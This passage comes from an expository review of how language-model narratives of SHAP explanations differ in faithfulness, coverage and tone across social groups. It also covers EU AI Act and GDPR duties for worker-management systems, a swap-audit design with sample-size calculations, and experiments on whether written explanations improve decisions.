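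SHAP had no such gaps when it used every feature, because its attributions add up to the prediction for everyone. Gaps appeared when it used fewer features. Narratives usually cover only the three or four largest attributions, so they may have a similar problem even when the full attribution table is exact.

Giving more weight to the cases that LIME got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets but didn't close them. In a simulation of law-school admissions, Balagopalan and colleagues estimated that unequal explanations could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. However, they took their assumptions about how explanations sway people from studies of a different task.

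*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) compared six explainers and found significant differences between groups in 30 of 162 tests, when chance alone would produce about eight. SHAP had differences in 8 of its 27 tests and LIME in only 3. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the two studies measured different things. Balagopalan's team tested whether an explanation reproduces the prediction. One test by Dai and colleagues adds noise to every feature outside the explanation's top five, which should hardly change the prediction if the explainer picked the right five. An explanation whose attributions add up exactly to the prediction can still fail this test.

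Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested six explainers on text classifiers, partly with pairs of sentences that differ only in gendered words such as "he" and "she". The quality of the explanations differed between female and male sentences even when the models had learned only from unbiased data, so biased training data is not the only cause of such differences.

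### Three versions of every prompt

Van den Bulck and colleagues treated the SHAP table as correct so they could study what happens when a language model turns it into text. They explained 100 unfavorable decisions from each of four public datasets.

| People | Decision | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants in 1970s Germany | Credit denied | Sex, age, foreign-worker status |
| Private-sector employees in Saudi Arabia | Promotion denied | Gender, age, health issues |
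| Secondary-school students in Portugal | Remedial classes required | Sex, age, health |
| Law students in the United States | Law-school admission denied | Gender, race |

Apart from the loans, the decisions are hypothetical. The employee data, for example, record who left the company, and the researchers imagined an employer that denies promotion to anyone likely to leave. The prediction models didn't use the protected attributes, and the researchers stated this in every prompt.

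Each of the five narrating models received three versions of the prompt. One disclosed the person's true protected attributes, one withheld them, and one swapped an attribute, for example by describing a woman as a man. Everything else stayed the same. *Who Gets the Better Story?* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, explored the subject for credit scoring alone and was one of their reasons for varying what the prompt discloses.

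The three versions allow five comparisons.

| Name | Comparison | What could cause a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Total disparity | Two groups, attributes disclosed | Feature values, protected attributes or both |
| Indirect disparity | Two groups, attributes withheld | Feature values |
| Disclosure disparity | The same people, attributes disclosed or withheld | Disclosure |
| Direct disparity | The same people, true or swapped attribute | The attribute's value |
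| Value disparity | People relabeled as members of a group and its actual members | Feature values |

When ages were disclosed, GPT-4o mini's narratives about the Saudi employees gave the most important feature the correct sign for 34% of employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% of older ones. This total disparity could come from the stated age or from something else in the records. When the researchers relabeled the younger employees as older, accuracy fell only from 34% to 32%. Accuracy was also much lower for the relabeled employees than for employees who really were older, at 31% compared with 68%. The lower accuracy for younger employees therefore came from the other values in their records, and the stated age made almost no difference.

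### Measuring coverage and tone

The researchers measured faithfulness by the shares of correct signs, ranks and values. They also measured coverage, or how much of the available information a narrative mentions, as three separate shares:

- the share of the top three features that it mentions
- the share of the protected attributes
- the share of the remaining features, which the researchers call secondary features

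The prediction model for law students uses six features. The three outside the top three are secondary, so a narrative that mentions one of them covers 33% of the secondary features.

For tone, the researchers counted words from a standard list of about 2,000 positive and 4,800 negative English words:

$$S=\frac{n_{\text{pos}}-n_{\text{neg}}}{n_{\text{pos}}+n_{\text{neg}}}.$$

On a scale from −1 to 1, a narrative with 14 positive and 6 negative words scores (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. All five models had positive averages, between 0.29 and 0.41, although every narrative explained an unfavorable decision.

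This measure is crude. The list comes from research on product reviews and counts "risk" as negative, although the word is hard to avoid in a narrative about credit risk. A phrase like "no problems" also counts as negative. These flaws matter less for comparisons within one dataset, which are the only ones the researchers made.

### Why mistakes can fall unequally on groups

A narrating model can make more mistakes about one group without any information about who belongs to it. Suppose that a model reverses the effect of a long lubrication interval in 90% of cases and makes no other mistakes. At a plant with two maintenance crews, half of the night crew's pumps have a long interval, but only a fifth of the day crew's do. The shares of narratives with the error are

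$$\text{night crew: }0.5\times0.9=45\%,\qquad \text{day crew: }0.2\times0.9=18\%.$$

The night crew would read more than twice as often that overdue greasing had contributed to an alarm, when it had actually lowered the estimate. A manager who judged the crews by these narratives would have a false reason to criticize the night crew. Removing the crew's name from the prompt wouldn't help, because the error depends only on the interval.

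The same thing happened with work experience in the employee data. GPT-4o mini gave the most important feature the correct sign for 37% of women and 70% of men. It wrongly described one to five years of experience as a drawback in 95% of cases. In the sample, 53% of women and 26% of men had that much experience. If experience was the most important feature for all of them, this error alone would affect about 50% of women (0.53 × 0.95) and 25% of men (0.26 × 0.95). That 25-point gap would be about three quarters of the observed 33-point gap.

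The tendency to invent reasons for a decision that no listed feature supports also affected groups unequally. All three top features pointed toward passing for 44% of students in poor health and 25% of those in good health. When the prompt left out health, Ministral 14B got 56% of signs right for students in poor health and 75% for the others. Mistral Large got 83% and 92% right.

Such mistakes can hurt a different group from the one we might expect. GPT-4o mini tended to rank the checking account first in loan narratives. When the researchers withheld the protected attributes, it got 64% of ranks right for applicants aged 30 or over and 86% for younger ones.

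Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 significant differences in faithfulness, none of them in narratives by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. They attribute the differences to feature values that conflict with a model's expectations or with the decision. This explanation fits most of the differences well, but their table lists the cause of six as unclear.

### What happens when the prompt includes race or health?

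Claude Sonnet 4.6 often stated in the law narratives that gender and race had played no role in the decision. It added this disclaimer for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones. When the researchers relabeled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell to 10%. When they withheld race and gender instead, it fell to 8%. The rest of each record was unchanged, so the stated race must have caused most of the difference.

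The disclaimers also took up space in narratives limited to 250 words. Narratives with a disclaimer covered 10.7% of the secondary features, and those without one covered 23.6%. For non-white applicants, average coverage fell from 28.0% to 14.7% when the prompt disclosed race and gender. The law data has only three secondary features, so this is a drop from 0.84 to 0.44 features per narrative. Instead of the disclaimer, an applicant might have read about a strong grade average.

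These two percentages are for the same non-white applicants under two prompts. The published averages imply that narratives about white applicants covered about 26% of the secondary features when the prompt disclosed race, but the difference between the groups is not among the significant findings. So there is good evidence that disclosing race reduced the amount of explanation non-white applicants received, and weaker evidence that they received less than white applicants.

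The disclaimer can also reassure people too much. The prediction model didn't use race, but other features can partly stand in for it. Balagopalan and colleagues could predict people's protected group from the remaining features better than chance in all four of their datasets, one of which comes from the same study of law students. The disclaimer therefore doesn't show that the decision was equally fair to every race, though an applicant could easily conclude that it does.

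Disclosing students' health led GPT-4o mini to make false statements. It mentioned health in 28% of narratives about students in poor health and 2% of those about students in good health. In nearly half of these mentions, it claimed that health had affected the outcome, although it was told in the prompt that the prediction model hadn't used health. Relabeling healthy students as being in poor health raised the share of narratives that mentioned health from 2% to 44%.

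The researchers count 34 significant differences in coverage, but many of these overlap. Half come from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and nearly all of that half concern the law disclaimer, which the researchers count separately as a mention of gender, a mention of race and a share of protected attributes.

### How large are the differences in tone?

GPT-4.1 wrote somewhat less positive narratives about boys than about girls, with average scores of 0.37 and 0.44. Relabeling the girls as boys lowered their score from 0.44 to 0.36, and there was no significant difference when sex was withheld, so the stated sex was the cause. However, the effect is small. In a narrative with 20 words from the list, the average scores correspond to 13.7 positive words for boys and 14.4 for girls.

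The tone score for Mistral Large's narratives about students under 17 changed more, falling from 0.42 to 0.29 when the prompt disclosed their age, a difference of about 1.3 words in 20. In the loan data, GPT-4o mini's score for older applicants fell from 0.04 to −0.03 when the prompt gave their age as 25. In these cases, the tone became more negative when the label indicated a group that people associate with worse results. Ministral 14B was an exception, because its narratives were more negative for women's loan records even when the prompt described the women as men. The researchers could explain only part of that gap.

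Six differences in tone were significant, bringing the total across all measures to 59. Some of the 59 are probably due to chance. The researchers corrected for multiple testing within each of hundreds of small batches of tests, which limits false findings in each batch but not across the whole study. The results on work experience and disclaimers are more convincing than isolated differences because several comparisons point to the same cause.

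Without a baseline, it is easy to mistake ordinary variation for unfairness. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, had five language models justify the same decisions about pairs of people who differed only in details such as a name that suggested their sex or race. The two justifications differed by 30 words on average, and all eight measures showed highly significant differences. But the test did not account for which person got the longer text, and two texts rarely have exactly the same length. Justifications for two people with typical men's names might have differed by a similar amount, but the study did not include that baseline.

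Some differences between groups remain when their direction is taken into account. Justifications about women were 17 words longer on average than those about men, and justifications about Muslims gave fewer distinct reasons than those about Christians. Justifications about white people and racial minorities differed by only 2 words on average, which was not significant. Veldanda also had no explainer, so couldn't check whether the reasons were true.

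### Do better models or withheld attributes solve the problem?

Using a more faithful narrating model and leaving protected attributes out of the prompt solve different parts of the problem. The table shows where Van den Bulck and colleagues found significant differences between social groups.

| Narrating models | Attributes disclosed | Attributes withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 | Coverage and tone | None |
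| Mistral Large, Ministral 14B and GPT-4o mini | Faithfulness and coverage | Faithfulness and coverage |

A more faithful model makes errors rarer for everyone, which also shrinks the gap between groups. If the error rate for long lubrication intervals fell from 90% to 3%, the error would appear in 1.5% of the night crew's narratives and 0.6% of the day crew's. The gap would be less than one percentage point instead of 27, although the night crew would still get the error two and a half times as often. A study with about 50 people in each group would almost certainly miss a gap this small, so the two best models may still have one. Newer models will probably make fewer of these errors, but they may not add fewer disclaimers, because the disclaimers came from the model with the most accurate signs and ranks in the study.

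The researchers worry that institutions with little money will choose cheaper models and give people less faithful explanations, but the savings per narrative are tiny. At the batch prices they list, a 2,000-token prompt and a 400-token narrative would cost about 0.6 cents with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.02 cents with Ministral 14B. Privacy is a better reason to choose a small model, since a company can run it on its own computers instead of sending personal records to a provider.

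Withholding the protected attributes removes most of the disclaimers, false claims about health and changes in tone caused by a label. It can't remove errors that come from feature values, and it sometimes makes them worse. GPT-4o mini falsely claimed that employees had few outside job offers in 6 of 38 cases when the attributes were disclosed and in 20 of 38 when they were withheld. Its share of correct values for women also fell, from 96% to 84%. Ministral 14B instead became more accurate for employees aged 21 to 30, getting 69% of signs right with the attributes disclosed and 81% with them withheld. A company that withholds an attribute therefore needs to check the accuracy of the narratives produced without it.

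Instructing a model to treat people equally is a less certain remedy than withholding their personal characteristics. Veldanda told two models to ignore these characteristics, or to write equally detailed and respectful explanations for everyone, and found that neither instruction significantly reduced differences in length or tone. The instructions may still have helped, because the measure includes ordinary variation between two texts, which no instruction about fairness would remove.

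Combining a faithful model with withheld attributes is the best option tested so far, but the tests could have missed fairly large differences. With 50 narratives in each group, a difference between 50% and 30% only just reaches significance before correction for multiple testing. Some groups were much smaller. Only 14 of the 100 employees had health issues, and only 2 of the loan applicants were not foreign workers. The researchers also compared one attribute at a time, so they could have missed a problem that affected only older women, for example.

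All the narratives were in English, and each came from a single run of the same prompt template. A template with a higher word limit might leave room for both the disclaimer and the secondary features. No applicants, employees or students read the narratives, so it is unclear whether a missing feature or a slightly colder tone would change what people understood or whether they contested the decision.

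### When is a difference legitimate?

Narratives should differ between people because their records differ. Van den Bulck and colleagues suggest that differences can be legitimate if they follow from feature values, but generally not if they follow from a protected attribute alone. In the law data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned undergraduate grades for 54% of women but 13% of men whom the researchers had relabeled as women. Women more often had grades above the average of accepted applicants, so the difference came from the grades and not the label. Dai and colleagues similarly argue that if a prediction model uses more features for one group, an explainer should give more complex explanations for that group, and that forcing them to be as simple as those for other groups could make them less accurate.

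This rule works for deciding what to include, but not for judging accuracy. The work-experience errors also followed from feature values, but a wrong sign is never personalization. Even accurate personalization can be one-sided. Across the law narratives, the models mentioned grades 45% of the time when the grades were above the average of accepted applicants and 25% of the time when they were below it. Applicants with lower grades were therefore told less often about something that may have hurt their chances.

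Protected attributes can sometimes justify differences between narratives. The researchers note that a medical explanation may need to refer to a patient's age or sex. In a factory, a narrative for an operator with hearing loss could suggest checking the vibration display instead of listening for a noisy bearing. The operator can then follow the advice, and the reasons for the alarm stay the same.

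Differences in explanations are easier to justify when people have different jobs. If only technicians grease the pump, the operator's explanation can leave out the lubrication interval, but it should include the load, which the operator controls. Two operators with the same duties need the same information about the pump. If one of them gets a shorter explanation because the prompt gives their age as 58, neither the evidence record nor the job justifies the difference.

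## What does fairness require when decisions affect workers?

An explanation of a worn bearing only has to be faithful and useful. If a manager can use an explanation to schedule, score or discipline a worker, it must also avoid blaming that worker without evidence and be as accurate and complete as the explanations for other workers. An employer can test part of this by changing only the name, shift or site in an evidence record and comparing the resulting explanations. EU law will give many workers a right to an explanation of such decisions, but it doesn't require explanations of equal quality.

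### Which explanations are about people?

*AI at Work* (Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, 2025) cites an OECD survey in which over 70% of managers said their companies used at least one automated tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate employees. The EU's AI Act classifies many AI tools of this kind as high-risk, so they are legal but must meet strict requirements. The table applies the Act and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) to typical factory uses. The guidelines are an interpretation and may still change.

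| Use | Possible harm from a bad explanation | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting tool wear or bearing failure | An unnecessary or missed repair | Not high-risk, unless a failure of the system would endanger people |
| Allocating shifts | Lost pay or worse hours | High-risk if it ranks workers by behavior, but not if it uses only availability or permits |
| Scoring performance | A missed promotion or dismissal | High-risk |
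| Finding the cause of a defect | Discipline for someone else's mistake | High-risk if the employer uses it to evaluate workers |
| Warning of danger | An injury | Exempt from the worker-management rules if used only for safety, but possibly a safety component of a machine |
| Rating suppliers | A lost contract | Not high-risk if it rates only companies |

Whether a system that explains defects is high-risk can depend on who reads its text. Under the draft guidelines, a system that helps workers by pointing out possible errors isn't high-risk if it alerts only the worker and doesn't push for more output. The same narrative about a cracked part could therefore be exempt on the operator's screen but high-risk in the supervisor's weekly report. The worker-management category could also cover some supplier ratings, such as one of a freelance welder who comes to the plant every week, because it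 includes self-employed people whose situation resembles that of employees.

An employer can't avoid the rules by having a manager sign off on each decision or by splitting the system up. Human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and the European Commission treats several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person. A narrating model that explains a performance score to a manager would therefore normally share the classification of the system that produced the score. The Commission's *Employment* page exempts a writing assistant that polishes promotion reports after managers have finished their evaluations, but a narrating model that supplies the reasons beforehand has much more influence on the decision.

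### How the night shift gets the blame

A worker's identity can be an input to the prediction model, or just a label in the evidence record that helps people trace a part. Other features can also stand in for it. Suppose that 4% of the parts from a plant's old machines are defective and 1% of those from its new machines, no matter who runs them. The night shift makes 80% of its parts on old machines and the day shift 20%. The defect rates are

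$$\text{night: }0.8\times4\%+0.2\times1\%=3.4\%,\qquad \text{day: }0.2\times4\%+0.8\times1\%=1.6\%.$$

If both shifts make the same number of parts, the average is 2.5%. A prediction model with data on the shift but not the machine's age would estimate 3.4% for a part made at night, and SHAP would attribute the extra 0.9 points to the shift. The narrative "Night work raises the risk of a defect" would then be faithful, but a manager could easily take it as criticism of the crew. If most of the night crew are immigrants, the shift is also a proxy for ethnic origin.

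Adding the machine's age corrects the prediction but not always the explanation. Suppose the new model relies only on age and estimates 4% for a part made at night on an old machine. Interventional SHAP correctly attributes all 1.5 points above the average to the machine. Conditional SHAP splits them between the shift and the machine's age:

$$\phi_{\text{shift}}=\tfrac12(3.4-2.5)+\tfrac12(4-4)=0.45,\qquad \phi_{\text{age}}=\tfrac12(4-2.5)+\tfrac12(4-3.4)=1.05.$$

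The night shift now gets 30% of the blame, although the model's prediction does not depend on the shift. This is another reason to use interventional values, at least in records that include information about workers.

### Do language models blame the operator?

The industrial trials described earlier didn't test whether language models attribute problems to operator error more readily than to equipment faults, so the evidence is indirect. Language models can default to one cause, as two of Klymenko's small models did when they attributed nearly every simulated fault to the instrument. GPT-4o mini sometimes wrongly gave a student's poor health as the cause of an outcome, and a model that makes this mistake might also give the label "trainee" as the cause of a defect. But the student example comes from education and from a model released in 2024, so it may not apply to manufacturing or to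 newer models.

The direction of any bias is also uncertain. Accident reports often give human error as the cause without explaining what led to it, and a language model could have learned to do the same from them. But companies train chatbots to be polite, which could make a model less likely to criticize a named person. It might then omit a real handling error, which other workers could repeat.

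There is even less evidence on differences between languages, roles and sites. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested only English narratives, so their results don't show whether a Polish-speaking operator would get an equally accurate text. The closest evidence on roles is Bayer and colleagues' study, in which AI professionals only imagined being workers. Tan and Hoffmann point out that even machines of the same build are engineered for specific purposes, so companies can't directly pool their data. A small site may therefore have too little data for an accurate prediction model, and its workers would get less reliable explanations however good the narrating model is.

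### A swap audit for a defect narrative

In another invented example, a prediction model estimates a 38% probability that a stamped metal bracket is cracked. The base value is 5%.

| Feature | Value | Plant average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes since the die was reground | 182,000 | 95,000 | +0.21 |
| Sheet thickness | 1.93 mm | 2.00 mm | +0.09 |
| Press speed | 42 strokes/min | 38 strokes/min | +0.06 |
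| Lubricant flow | 1.3 l/min | 1.1 l/min | −0.03 |

The record also includes the operator's name, the shift and the site, which the prediction model doesn't use, but the record doesn't show who set the press speed. "The press ran faster than usual, which raised the estimate" is faithful, but "The operator ran the press too fast" is not, because a supervisor or an automatic program may have chosen the speed. Both sentences have the correct sign, so checking sign accuracy alone wouldn't catch the unsupported accusation.

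An audit could work as follows.

1. Collect real defect records with a variety of main causes, including worn tools, poor material and unusual settings.
2. Make two copies of each record that differ in a single label, such as "day shift" and "night shift". For names, use many different ones from each group, because one name may have associations of its own.
3. Generate narratives from both copies several times, with the same prompt and settings that the plant normally uses.
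4. Do the same with two identical copies to measure how much the text varies anyway.
5. Replace the names and other labels in the narratives with neutral placeholders before passing them to the extraction model, which could have the same bias as the narrating model.
6. Compare the causes named, sign accuracy, the features covered, length and tone.

If the shift is an input to the prediction model, changing it would also change the prediction and the attributions. The audit would then measure the effect of the whole system, not just the narrating model.

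Suppose the plant generates 200 pairs and counts how often each version names the operator as a cause.

| | Day version names the operator | Day version doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Night version names the operator** | 30 | 28 |
| **Night version doesn't** | 10 | 132 |

The night versions name the operator in 58 cases (29%) and the day versions in 40 (20%). In 28 pairs only the night version names the operator, and in 10 only the day version does. McNemar's test for paired data uses only these 38 pairs. If the label had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.5% of the time.

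A swap audit can't find the problem with the old machines because that unfairness comes from the evidence, not the label. To find it, an engineer has to check whether the record omits something that differs between the shifts. The plant should also withhold the labels and compare error rates for real records from each shift.

### How many pairs are enough?

Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which only one version names the operator, and $d$ the difference between the two versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an audit needs about

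$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{q}+0.84\sqrt{q-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

pairs. The table shows the result for a difference of ten percentage points ($d=0.10$).

| Only the night version names the operator | Only the day version does | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1% | 92 |
| 15% | 5% | 155 |
| 24% | 14% | 296 |

More random variation in the text means more pairs, so a plant should estimate $q$ in a small pilot first.

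These numbers assume that every pair comes from a different record. Five pairs from the same record are less informative because they tend to have similar results. If the correlation between them is 0.3, the plant needs $1+4\times0.3=2.2$ times as many pairs, so 155 pairs become 341, which takes 69 records with five pairs each. The 690 narratives, two per pair, would cost around $4 at the earlier estimate of about 0.6 cents each for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and collecting 69 suitable records is likely to be harder than paying for the text.

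Testing three labels on five measures means 15 comparisons. If they were independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% significance level by 15 keeps that chance to at most 5% but raises the number of pairs needed from 155 to 283. For length, only 71 pairs are needed to detect an average difference of 10 words without this correction, if the differences have a standard deviation of 30 words.

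### What does the EU AI Act require, and when?

The rules for high-risk AI systems used to manage workers were supposed to apply from August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until December 2027, and the rules for safety components of products until August 2028. It didn't change the wording of the four articles in this table.

| Article | Requirement | Applies from |
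|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | The system's provider must enable the employer to interpret its output | December 2, 2027 |
| 14, human oversight | The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, and override it | December 2, 2027 |
| 26, notice | The employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before using the system | December 2, 2027 |
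| 86, explanation | The employer must explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision on request | Not postponed, but unclear in practice |

According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, workers can ask for an explanation if a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to be "clear and meaningful", but it doesn't have to include attributions. For example, a worker who lost the best-paid shifts might be told that the system ranked them low because they had declined earlier offers, and that the manager accepted the ranking.

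Before the amendment, Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the starting date for this right. The EU didn't postpone Article 86 of the Act, but it did postpone the rules that define high-risk systems, so it's unclear whether a worker can use the right before December 2027.

The European Union exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when its rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A company could introduce a scoring system in November 2027, before the rules apply, and keep using it without meeting the requirements. Replacing the language model that explains the scores with a newer one might count as a significant change, but that isn't certain.

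Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a person, with no record that would let the driver find out what went wrong. They argue that responsibility must lie with the companies that design, make and deploy such systems, not with workers. They also worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The adopted definition should still include it, because it covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

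Their criticism of the separate treatment of machinery is stronger. The amendment removed machinery from the Act's directly applicable high-risk rules and gave the Commission until August 2028 to add similar requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. These requirements must reflect the Act's rules on automatic logs, transparency and human oversight, so future forklifts should keep better records. But they don't have to reflect Article 26, which contains the duty to notify workers. The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as worker management, so a driver could have a right under the Act to an explanation of a lost shift but not of a failed brake.

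### Data protection, and a comparison with Illinois

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a narrative about a named operator is personal data, so the operator can ask for a copy and have false statements corrected. Workers can therefore already challenge a statement such as "The operator ran the press too fast" without waiting for the AI Act.

The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind significant, fully automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that providing a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that the company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result, which is essentially a counterfactual explanation. Many factory decisions fall outside this right because a manager exercises real judgment. Article 86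 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output.

The July amendment lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, to detect bias if other data isn't sufficient. Employers that use these systems may do this but don't have to. They would need this permission to compare real error rates between ethnic groups, but not to run a swap audit with invented names.

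Illinois regulates the outcome more directly. Since January 2026, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal. It also bars them from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups, which could matter to a company that compares workers at different sites. Employers must tell employees when they use AI for such decisions, but the amendment that introduced these rules gives employees no right to an explanation.

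### Does anyone have to provide equal explanations?

Article 86 sets a standard for each explanation but doesn't require employers to compare them. Suppose a company's explanations give the wrong reason for 2% of decisions about the day shift and 10% about the night shift. Each explanation may look clear and meaningful to the worker who receives it, and no single worker could discover the difference. Article 13 requires providers to report, where appropriate, how well a system performs for particular groups. A provider could probably satisfy this by reporting only the accuracy of the scores, even if the explanations of those scores were much worse for one group.

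The consumer organization BEUC (2026) argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This is a better test than whether an explanation is easy to understand, because a worker who receives the wrong reason will probably contest the wrong thing. Showing that one group receives wrong reasons more often would still require a comparison between groups.

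Discrimination law could help workers in some cases. In the Danfoss case of 1989, the Court of Justice ruled that if a pay system is completely opaque and women earn less on average, the employer has to prove that the system doesn't discriminate. A court might apply similar reasoning to performance scores with unreliable explanations. But the women in Danfoss were paid less, and it's doubtful that a worse explanation alone would count as a disadvantage.

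Workers' representatives may be able to negotiate more protection than the law requires. German works councils have a legal say in the introduction of technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance, so they could consent only if the employer agrees to regular swap audits and a limit on the difference in error rates between shifts.

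## Do written explanations improve decisions?

People like written explanations and often understand a prediction better with one. But several experiments that counted correct decisions found no gain over showing the prediction alone, and a written explanation can make people more willing to follow a wrong prediction. The clearest gains came in tasks where readers could check the explanation against a text in front of them. An operator who is given a prediction about a bearing has no such text to check.

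### What do readers gain?

Martens and colleagues tested their XAIstories in four surveys. In the first, 82 laypeople explained in their own words why an image classifier had made a mistake, then compared their explanation with a story that GPT-4 had based on a counterfactual. Participants found the story at least as convincing as their own explanation in 75% of cases. The figure was 67% for stories that GPT-4 wrote without the counterfactual, so most of the stories' appeal didn't depend on it.

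In the second survey, 66 laypeople found SHAP-based stories convincing in 93% of cases. They couldn't see the SHAP values, so they couldn't check the stories against them. In the third survey, 36 data scientists who could see the values were convinced in 78% of cases.

The fourth survey also tested comprehension. Sixty-eight laypeople answered four questions about credit predictions, once with a story and once with a SHAP chart.

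| Question | Story | SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which summary best describes the reasons? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would a change in two features affect the output? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the loan? (share agreeing with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. The first is very large, but GPT-4 was prompted to end each story with a summary, which probably made it easier to pick the right one. The story and the chart also concerned different applicants, so some versions of a question may have been easier than others.

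Only the last row is about a decision, and the stories made no difference to it. That row counts agreement with the prediction model whether or not the model was right, so it doesn't measure whether the decisions were good.

A newer experiment relied on people's own ratings and didn't test whether they understood the predictions or made better decisions. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts from explainers, with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, the text raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The effect sizes were 0.47 and 0.39 (the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes). Perceived understanding rose most for two manufacturing charts, by 0.53 for one about a suspected circuit-board defect and by 0.41 for one about the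 factors that drive product quality. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most. Gains were similar in an earlier sample of 63 people who read texts by GPT-4o.

The predictions were the same with and without the text, so more trust in them is an improvement only if people trusted them too little before. The text about the circuit board also cited the Siemens factory result, in which heatmaps raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, because the model was prompted to include such figures. Citing this result endorses the system and may account for some of the extra trust.

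Smaller studies have the same limitation. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), laypeople's average clarity score rose from 1.55 for SHAP alone to 3.28 with a text that included context. Medical experts needed little help and preferred short texts. The machining engineers in the tool-wear trial also gave only ratings.

### High scores without an explainer

In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of the process affect the quality of a narrative. The task was to forecast a French household's electricity use for the next week. They combined four forecasting models, three explainer conditions (SHAP, LIME and none), three language models and eight ways of prompting to produce 660 narratives about three different weeks. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 scored each narrative from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance to laypeople, relevance to experts, and helpfulness.

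| What varied | Average score |
|---|---|
| Language model | DeepSeek-R1 4.66, GPT-4o 4.29, Llama 3 8B 3.90 |
| Explainer | SHAP 4.28, LIME 4.28, none 4.24 |
| Machine-learning model | XGBoost 4.38, random forest 4.23, neural network 4.19 |
| Prompt | From 4.01 to 4.44 |

The choice of language model accounted for up to half of the variation in a score, and the explainer for about 2% at most. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the judges, which may explain some of its lead. The best prompting method merged several drafts into one but used seven times as many tokens as a simple request, which scored 4.35.

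The fourth forecasting model, a classical statistical one, was more accurate than the random forest and the neural network, and experts can read its formula directly. Yet the narratives about it scored lowest when none of the models had an explainer. The researchers suspect that language models were trained on fewer plain-language accounts of such formulas.

The explainer had little effect on the scores. Even for accuracy, narratives without attributions scored 4.49, compared with 4.53 for SHAP and 4.57 for LIME. The judges checked each narrative only against the information in its prompt, so it could score well by describing the forecast and the model's past errors without explaining how the model made that forecast. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured quality, not usefulness.

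### Five tests of usefulness

Their follow-up, *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), tests usefulness directly. The researchers kept XGBoost, SHAP and the simple prompt, and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write narratives about 60 weekly forecasts. The same two language models then acted as readers and made 2,730 judgments in five experiments. They always saw the forecast and its inputs, and in the comparisons below they also saw the SHAP values.

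| Task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, with a narrative about this week or another week | 45.0% | 47.9% (this week), 45.8% (another week) |
| Predict how the forecast changes if three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
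| Recognize a normal input as reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognize a falsified input as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

In the fourth experiment, the narratives accompanied only the five earlier weeks. The last two rows belong to the fifth.

None of the differences in the first four rows is significant, but narratives could still be useful. In the third experiment, for instance, the narrative could have lowered the odds of a correct answer by a fifth, or it could have more than doubled them.

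Estimating the error was also nearly impossible. Of the four possible answers, "medium" was right for 29 of the 60 forecasts, so always choosing it would have scored 48.3%, more than the judges scored in either of the first two experiments. A narrative can't help much if the data don't contain the answer. The judges apparently had the same task and information in both experiments, but with the narrative they scored 39.2% in one and 47.9% in the other, a difference larger than any effect of the text.

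The second experiment used a narrative about a different week as a placebo. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 without a narrative, 3.95 with the matching narrative, and 3.90 with the placebo. The increase was significant for the matching narrative and just short of significant for the placebo, and the difference between the two narratives was not significant. The judges therefore seem to have gained confidence more from having a text than from its content. The effect is small, though, and in the first experiment most of the added confidence came from the SHAP values and error figures.

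The strongest result comes from the fifth experiment, in which Lukassen and colleagues falsified the household's recent consumption, making it far too low in the cold season and far too high in the warm season. XGBoost and SHAP processed these out-of-distribution inputs as usual, and the language models wrote narratives that matched the new attributions. With these narratives, the judges recognized half as many of the falsified inputs. DeepSeek-R1's detection rate fell from 55% to 29%. GPT-4o detected only 5% without the narratives and 0.8% with them, so the drop comes mostly from DeepSeek-R1.

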